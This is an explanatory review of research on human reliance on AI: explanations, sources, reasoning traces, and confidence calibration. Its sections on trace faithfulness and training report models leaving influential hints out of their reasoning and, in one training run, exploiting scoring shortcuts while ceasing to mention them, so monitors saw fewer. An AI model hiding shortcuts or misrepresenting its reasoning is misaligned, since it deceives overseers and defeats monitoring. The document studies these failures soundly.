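In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people decide whether to rely on AI by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit, perhaps without realising it. Some researchers had taken results like those above to mean that people cannot help relying on AI. But in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

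An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose someone would spend up to ten minutes to get a right answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person always gets the right answer by doing the task themselves. The value of each strategy is the expected value of the answer minus the time it takes, in minutes:

| Strategy | Easy task (1 minute) | Hard task (6 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
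| Accept the AI's answer unchecked | 8 | 8 |
| Do the task without the AI | 9 | 4 |
| Check a clear explanation (half a minute) and do the task if it fails | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Check a laborious explanation (2 minutes) and do the task if it fails | 7.8 | 6.8 |

The 9.3, for instance, is 10 minus 0.5 minutes for checking and 0.2 minutes for the one-minute task, which the person has to do one time in five.

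On the easy task, people do best by catching the AI's errors whether or not they have an explanation. On the hard task without an explanation, the best strategy is to accept everything, errors included. A clear explanation makes checking the better choice, but a laborious one does not. In general, checking is better than accepting blindly when:

cost of checking < (1 − AI's accuracy) × (value of a right answer − cost of doing the task)

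If a right answer to the hard task were worth 20 minutes instead of 10, even the laborious explanation would be worth checking. The formula also implies that as systems improve, people have less reason to check for the errors that remain. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, checking the original hard task is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five seconds.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze. The drawn path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares wide. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too but found none. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"),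 people accepted as many wrong answers as with no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each right answer reduced overreliance.

In one version, the path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when they know it is wrong.

These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a path that crossed a wall, so anyone who looked carefully could always find the error. But wrong answers to the law school questions came with good arguments.

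Fok and Weld conclude more generally from such cases that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. When checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. Suppose a person sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and an AI does so with only 10%. If the AI's explanations always let the person recognise its right answers, the person can accept those and sort the rest unaided, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

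Many answers can't be checked using the explanation or sources shown with them. A path to one exit shows that a maze has a way out, but not that this exit is closer than two others. A path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. No explanation or source can show a court whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the answer depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Checking also takes some knowledge of the subject. A quotation from a regulation can settle a question for a caseworker who knows which regulation applies, but may not help a claimant who doesn't.

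### Sources and evidence for language models' answers

Answers to factual questions are among the easier ones to check. If a chatbot says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can verify the answer in seconds. This makes sources a natural form of explanation for language models' answers, provided people look at them.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared explanations with sources in a 2025 experiment. According to *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Kim and colleagues also found that inconsistencies in a model's output can alert people that it is unreliable.

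Warren, Shklovski and colleagues note in *Show me the evidence* (2026) that Kim's participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, so this benefit did not come mainly from reading the sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites, which Kim's team had vetted for accuracy, may have mattered more than the contents. If so, a link to a respectable site that doesn't support the answer might reassure people just as well.

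Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the answer. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims that a language model had judged true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents the model had used, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw a written justification of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

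This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no reliable difference between the three groups, so the written explanations did not measurably change overreliance. The explanations did replace some of the reading, since 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

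Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions. The setting also encouraged people to read them. In an early trial, participants judged whether each claim was true, and they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and left out the names of the sources. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents more if they contained statistics, which an unreliable source can supply as easily as a reliable one.

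The explanations of certainty came from a method that Sun and Warren developed with two colleagues. It finds passages where the claim and the documents agree or conflict, then has the model describe how these affect its certainty. Participants rated these explanations about as useful as ordinary justifications, and some found them contradictory, even though pointing to the places worth checking seems ideal for calibrating trust.

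Sun's thesis includes the paper on this method and the experiment with 208 people, so it is not a second test. The correlation between trust and reliance in the thesis comes from the same participants.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues' system, PaperTrail, gives researchers much more detailed evidence. It breaks a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into individual claims, then matches the answer's claims with those in the papers. Users can see which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers each revised two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers.

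Average trust in the language model was 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. To measure reliance, the researchers compared each draft with the person's final version, ignoring minor words:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference. People became more sceptical of the model but did not rewrite more of its text.

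The time and effort of checking probably explain part of this. People had about 20 minutes for each text, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. They also found it harder to use than the simpler interface. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers had already excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the features and some who said the delays kept them from engaging. The remaining 26 were therefore probably more diligent than average.

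The measure of reliance also reflects only how much people edited, not how well. Someone who found the one false number in a draft and corrected it would score close to 1, as if they had hardly checked. The experiment did not establish how much trust the model deserved, so it is unclear whether the drop in trust improved calibration.

### Interpreting the null results

Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental results on explanations and recorded whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the team beat both the person and the AI. The team beat both in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so without explanations.

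This supports their theory less strongly than it first appears to, because they classified the explanations after the results were known, and the line between verifiable and unverifiable isn't always clear. A simple count also gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

Explanations may have had an effect even in a study counted as a failure, because success meets a demanding standard: people using the AI must do better than both people alone and the AI alone. People who judged hotel reviews did far better with the AI's help than without it, but their result counts as a failure because the AI alone did better still. If a hospital must have a doctor make the final decision, the more relevant comparison may be between doctors who see explanations and doctors who see only the AI's recommendation.

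Null results also differ in how large an effect they rule out. Bansal and colleagues' beer review task had about 100 people in each group, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups was less than 2 percentage points. The group with highlighting scored about 1 point lower, so highlighting is unlikely to have raised scores by more than about 1 point. The PaperTrail experiment had only 26 people, who varied widely in how much they edited, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

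Even a precise average can hide large effects that cancel out. If explanations raise people's accuracy by 4 points when the AI is right and lower it by 16 points when the AI is wrong, they will not change overall accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time. The same explanations would raise overall accuracy by 3 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and lower it by 4 points with one that is right 60% of the time. In all three cases, people would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

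## A model's written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before answering. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In an example from *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a model works out how much more money Betty needs to buy a $100 wallet. She has half the price, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The model adds $50, $15 and $30 to get $95 and concludes that she needs another $5. It then writes "Let me double-check", repeats the sum, tries algebra and gets the same answer.

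*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) points out that developers first had models reason step by step to make their answers more accurate. People only later began using this written reasoning, or trace, as an explanation. A trace looks like an explanation because it comes before the answer and reads like a person working through a problem.

As with other explanations, whether a model's reasoning trace reflects what drove the answer is a separate question from whether reading it helps a person judge the answer.

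### What products show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few models that show the whole reasoning trace. A product can also show only the answer, perhaps after a message that the AI is thinking.

A summary of a reasoning trace can introduce errors or leave out a step the reader needed. Full traces avoid this problem but can be very long. Felder and colleagues cite a small DeepSeek model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on mathematical questions.

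### Testing whether a trace reflects what drove the answer

Researchers can't simply compare the trace with what really happened inside the model, so they test something narrower:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, treat the hint as the likely cause.
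4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

Suppose a hint changes 100 of 500 answers, and the traces for 40 of those 100 mention it. The rate is 40%. The other 400 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the worked examples' answers in a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these features changed the models' answers without being mentioned in the written reasoning.

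In 2025 an Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen ran the test on newer reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers only 35.5% of the time. A reader therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model or with one kind of influence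 holds for another.

The rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares traces with the final answers that users read, in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Words related to the hint appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no such words in about 63% of the cases where the trace contained them.

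Those figures come from a crude keyword search. Words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for reasons unrelated to a hint, and a trace can mention a professor's opinion without indicating that the opinion determined the answer. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made without the hint, in which case there was no influence to report.

A low acknowledgement rate does not mean that the rest of a trace is false. In a multiple-choice test, a hint can replace the reasoning entirely, but a model may need its written steps to complete a long calculation. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much models' answers depend on these steps by cutting traces short and inserting mistakes into them. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task.

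### How training can change what a trace reveals

Training rewards a model for good results, and the model may learn to get those rewards through shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

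During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the model by counting mentions in its reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

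The report also compares this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

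A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that Anthropic has made similar mistakes. It warns that a misleading reasoning trace could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on such traces. It notes that the safety claims in Anthropic's risk report do not rely much on reading traces.

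Training can also produce uninformative traces even when it doesn't penalize the reasoning. Yanda Chen's team found that when rewards for outcomes led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A user can't tell from a trace what kind of training shaped it.

### Whether reading a trace helps people judge an answer

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, both the participants and the AI had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either education or experience. The researchers told them the AI did not have this score.

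Participants first decided on each candidate themselves, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision. One group saw no reasoning, a second saw brief reasoning that followed one path to the recommendation, and a third saw extensive reasoning that followed three paths.

When participants knew about personality fit, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning from it, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Knowing about personality fit raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the AI's reasoning, but by only 15.0 points with extensive reasoning. Part of this difference may come from a higher starting point, because the reasoning had modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when participants had no knowledge of their own to add.

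The effect on agreement is small, but it appeared even though people knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already committed to an answer. Both conditions should have protected them from it, and committing to an answer first had reduced overreliance in the experiment with photographs of meals.

Readers also miss faults in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest, then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

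| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who missed an error in the reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, about the same as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave an average of 1.99. The question prompted everyone to consider whether there was an error, so ordinary users may notice fewer.

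Missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning of six models that Park and colleagues examined, occurring in roughly 56% to 68% of the samples. Some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating, so failing to report one isn't always a failure of judgement. Another model, prompted to find missing steps, caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

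People also reported errors more often when the reasoning had a hedged tone (50.4% of the time) than when it had a confident one (40.5%). These averages appear to include the reasoning with no planted error, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to report anything, as well as worse at spotting real errors.

### Comparing traces with other explanations

Palod and colleagues compared traces, summaries and two kinds of argument that another model wrote after the answer. They divided 125 high school graduates evenly into five groups. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science and mathematics but mostly could not solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

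| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

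The last column measures resolution, or how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' data, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

Their measure of "false trust" points the same way. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

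false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

This was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with a trace, and lowest, at 40.9%, with arguments for and against. Only the arguments for and against both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a few points.

None of these rankings is secure, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The difference between two groups therefore has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, and probably more because each person made several judgements. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be due to chance. The increases in right answers accepted with traces and with one-sided arguments only just exceed the margin. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, wrote the summaries, so those in current products might do better or worse.

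People were poor judges of whether a text showed how the AI had reached its answer. They said that the trace helped them understand this in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right in 66.7%. Confusing traces may therefore have helped people by making them more wary of the answers.

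### Making errors easier to find

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim and colleagues asked 50 people to look for planted errors in reasoning laid out in six ways.

| Format | Found the step with the error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One chain chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
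| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain text did best on both measures of error detection, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan.

The task was much easier than checking a typical trace because the reasoning averaged fewer than four steps. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could spot a mistake by comparing versions. Each format received at most 50 judgements, split between flawed and correct reasoning, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

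Felder and colleagues designed ReTrace for longer traces. It uses a second model to divide the text into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking or revising it, and giving the final answer. Users first see a short summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. One layout shows the phases as blocks, and another shows them on a timeline whose sections reflect how many steps each phase took.

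In an experiment with 18 people, both layouts helped participants describe the model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, than the raw text did. This is evidence that people can understand a long trace if they have help navigating it. But understanding the model's strategy is only part of judging the answer, and the second model's summaries could contain errors.

### What a skilled reader can check

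The best case for showing traces is that readers can check them for errors, even if the traces are not fully faithful. If the trace about Betty's wallet had put her grandparents' gift at $15, a reader could have found the mistake without knowing anything about the network that produced it. An engineer can check a formula in the same way, and a benefits adviser can check whether the trace uses the right savings limit. Hiding the trace prevents readers with the skill and time from making these checks. A summary may be enough to locate the relevant step, but readers will sometimes need the original text to check it.

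A wrong step does not prove that the answer is wrong, because the model may correct the step later or the answer may not depend on it. Palod and colleagues cite research that found the correctness of traces to be only loosely related to that of answers. The sensible response to a wrong step is to redo that part of the problem. Finding no wrong step gives limited reassurance, particularly because readers often overlook missing steps.

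For some tasks, a developer can make the steps faithful by design. Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed having the model translate a question into a program, which a computer then runs to produce the answer. A caseworker checking a benefit calculation made this way would know that the steps on the screen had produced the final figure, but the model could still have translated the claim into the wrong program. Young notes that the method does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

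Traces are much less useful for ruling out a hidden influence. Suppose a claimant suspects that an AI system recommended refusing their claim because of their nationality. A trace that covers only their savings can't rule this out, since models often leave out influences that changed their answers. An auditor with access to the system could change the nationality on the form and nothing else, then run each version several times. If the recommendation consistently changed, that would be strong evidence that nationality had affected it, regardless of the trace's contents.

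## Communicating uncertainty

A reader who can't check how an AI system reached an answer can still use an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. The estimate helps only if it tracks the system's errors and the reader acts on it.

### What the uncertainty is about

A language model writes by giving each possible next word (strictly, each token) a probability and then picking one. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give "Canberra" a 55% chance of being the first word and "The", as in "The capital is Canberra", a 40% chance. The probability is split between two ways to begin, but nearly every version of the answer would be right. Liao and Vaughan warn that a model can look uncertain just because a correct answer has many synonyms. A model can also look certain when it is wrong, as when it invents a book and gives every word of the title a high probability.

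Most people who ask a factual question want to know how likely the answer is to be true. That likelihood can be hard to define when a long answer is right in outline but wrong in one detail. Other questions have no single right answer. If a chatbot says it is 60% confident in recommending Lisbon over Rome for a holiday, no fact could prove that number right or wrong. The user would learn more from a comparison of the two cities.

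The source of the uncertainty also determines whether checking would help. Nobody can improve on a 50% forecast for a fair coin toss, but a user who sees 50% confidence beside a tax deadline can look it up.

Liao and Vaughan helped run an early test of which kind of uncertainty to show, in which 30 programmers used a tool that suggests code. The tool highlighted either nothing, the words the model was least likely to generate, or the words a second model predicted programmers would edit. Highlighting the likely edits helped programmers work more efficiently, and they preferred it. Highlighting the improbable words gave little benefit. This makes sense, because a variable can have a dozen equally good names, so an improbable one isn't necessarily a mistake.

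### How developers obtain a confidence score

The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. If the three words of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Longer answers get lower products simply because they contain more words, so developers often use the geometric mean instead, here the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Both numbers reflect how likely the wording was more than whether the answer is true. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that outsiders cannot see these probabilities for most commercial models.

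Another method is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Software first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1848" and "It was signed in 1848" count as the same answer. It can then calculate the semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group × natural logarithm of that share)

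Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1848 in seven answers out of ten, to 1846 in two and to 1850 in one. The semantic entropy is 0.80, compared with 2.30 if all ten answers had given different dates. This method handles synonyms, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

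The third option, asking the model how confident it is, works with any chatbot and takes only one request. But the reply is itself generated text, and the model may have learned to sound surer than it should. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, mention one proposed cause: companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer confident ones.

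### Measuring confidence against accuracy

A system has good confidence calibration if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

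ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the group × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|)

The Brier score instead looks at each answer separately. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose system A gives 70% confidence for all of 100 answers, and 70 are right. System B gives 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 are right. Both have an ECE of zero because accuracy equals confidence in every group.

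The Brier score is 0.21 for A and 0.17 for B. For A, each right answer contributes (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and each wrong one 0.7², or 0.49, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49. For B, the 90% answers average 0.09 and the 50% answers average 0.25. B scores better because its confidence varies with its accuracy, so only B's confidence helps a user choose which answers to check. A user with time to check 50 answers would find 25 of B's 30 errors by choosing the less confident half, but would have to choose at random with A and would find about 15.

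A third system, C, has the opposite combination of strengths. It gives 95% confidence for 70 answers, all correct, and 85% confidence for 30 answers, all wrong.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 50 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | About 15 of 30 |
| B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 25 of 30 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |

AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called resolution when applied to a person's trust. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. C separates right and wrong answers perfectly but has the worst Brier score of the three systems. Someone who knew C's record would find it the most useful, but a newcomer would see 85% and probably not check the answer.

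A low ECE, like an average accuracy score, can hide poor performance for one group. System A's 70% accuracy could be the average of 90% in English and 50% in Welsh.

### Whether hedging words match accuracy

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, so researchers have to turn phrases into numbers before they can use these measures. Tao and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident model-written phrases sounded, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. They discarded ratings outside a typical range, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Many of the discarded ratings probably came from careless raters, but some may reflect real disagreement about what a phrase means.

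They then compared methods on several models, including GPT-5-mini. It answered about 20% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions, and nearly 60% on NQ-Open.

| Source of GPT-5-mini's confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary wording | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Its wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
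| A number it gave on request | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Agreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

On SimpleQA, the confidence suggested by the model's ordinary wording was off by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge helped on both tests. Agreement among repeated answers gave the best calibration, but the confidence number the model gave when asked was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer's choice between methods may therefore depend on whether users need an accurate percentage or a list of answers to check first.

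A model's words can also fail to match its own internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from agreement among repeated answers. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, scored this match for each claim in an answer:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |how decisive the wording is − internal confidence|

For example, suppose a model states one claim without hedging (decisiveness 1.0) and repeats it every time it is asked again (confidence 1.0). It introduces a second claim with "possibly" (decisiveness 0.5), although 90% of its repeated answers support that claim (confidence 0.9). The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

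Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that the models' wording largely failed to reflect their internal confidence. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly, but prompting the models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%. Some methods designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy made the match between wording and confidence worse, so developers can't assume that improving one will improve the other. The scores are approximate because another model rated how decisive the wording was, and its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.67 with people's.

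A mismatch might do less harm if each model used hedges in its own consistent way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, developers could translate the word for users. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set, then used it to predict the model's confidence when it used the same phrase again.

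For GPT-5, these predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other kinds. A numerical translation of "perhaps" based on history questions might therefore mislead someone who asks about chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases reflected very similar levels of confidence, which makes them easy to predict but gives the user little information.

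Most models ranked phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from answers with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those answers, the average correlation between a model's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

Models can have trouble choosing suitable words for probabilities even when given the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, mostly small but including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 simulated predictions about events such as floods or cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of another seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually made the same choices when given the same input, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers. They did worse at describing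 certainty than likelihood. Giving them the exact summary figures did not solve the problem.

A developer with a reliable probability can avoid this last difficulty by having ordinary software pick the phrase from a fixed table or by showing the number.

### How people use confidence scores

An early experiment found that accurate confidence scores can help people calibrate their trust in an AI without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw information from an AI, and chose between its prediction and their own. Half of the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. In some versions, participants had to decide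 whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

Participants who saw confidence scores chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while participants who did not see them chose it at about the same rate whatever its confidence. Those who saw the scores made the case-by-case adjustment that calibrated trust requires, even when the AI's prediction was hidden. But the scores did not make final decisions more accurate.

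Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for the AI and the participants. The AI was right on 75% of cases, and people working alone were right on 65%. Participants seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and when it was low they had reason to doubt the AI but no better answer of their own. A confidence score is more likely to help someone who has information the system lacks or who can look up the answer.

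A follow-up with nine more people replaced the scores with charts of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. The charts had no detectable effect on trust or accuracy. Because so few people took part, the experiment is much better evidence that confidence scores affect trust than that explanations don't.

In a more realistic setting, experienced users paid little attention to confidence scores, with good reason. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 skilled players worked with 16 AI systems. On the questions where teams could confer, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, slightly better than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

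One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between AI answers for 54.8% of the decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence scores for only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time. When the players and an AI disagreed, the scores were also little better than chance at indicating which answer was right, and they did not strongly predict whether players would switch.

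In one case, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Different people had built the two systems, and nothing ensured that 93% from one meant a higher chance of being correct than 87% from the other.

Agreement could also mislead the players. When their first answer was wrong and one AI repeated it, they rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. These results are observational and rely partly on the reasons people gave aloud, so they can't show what players would have done with better scores.

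### How people respond to hedged language

Small changes of wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's", though a writer might use the two phrases interchangeably. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

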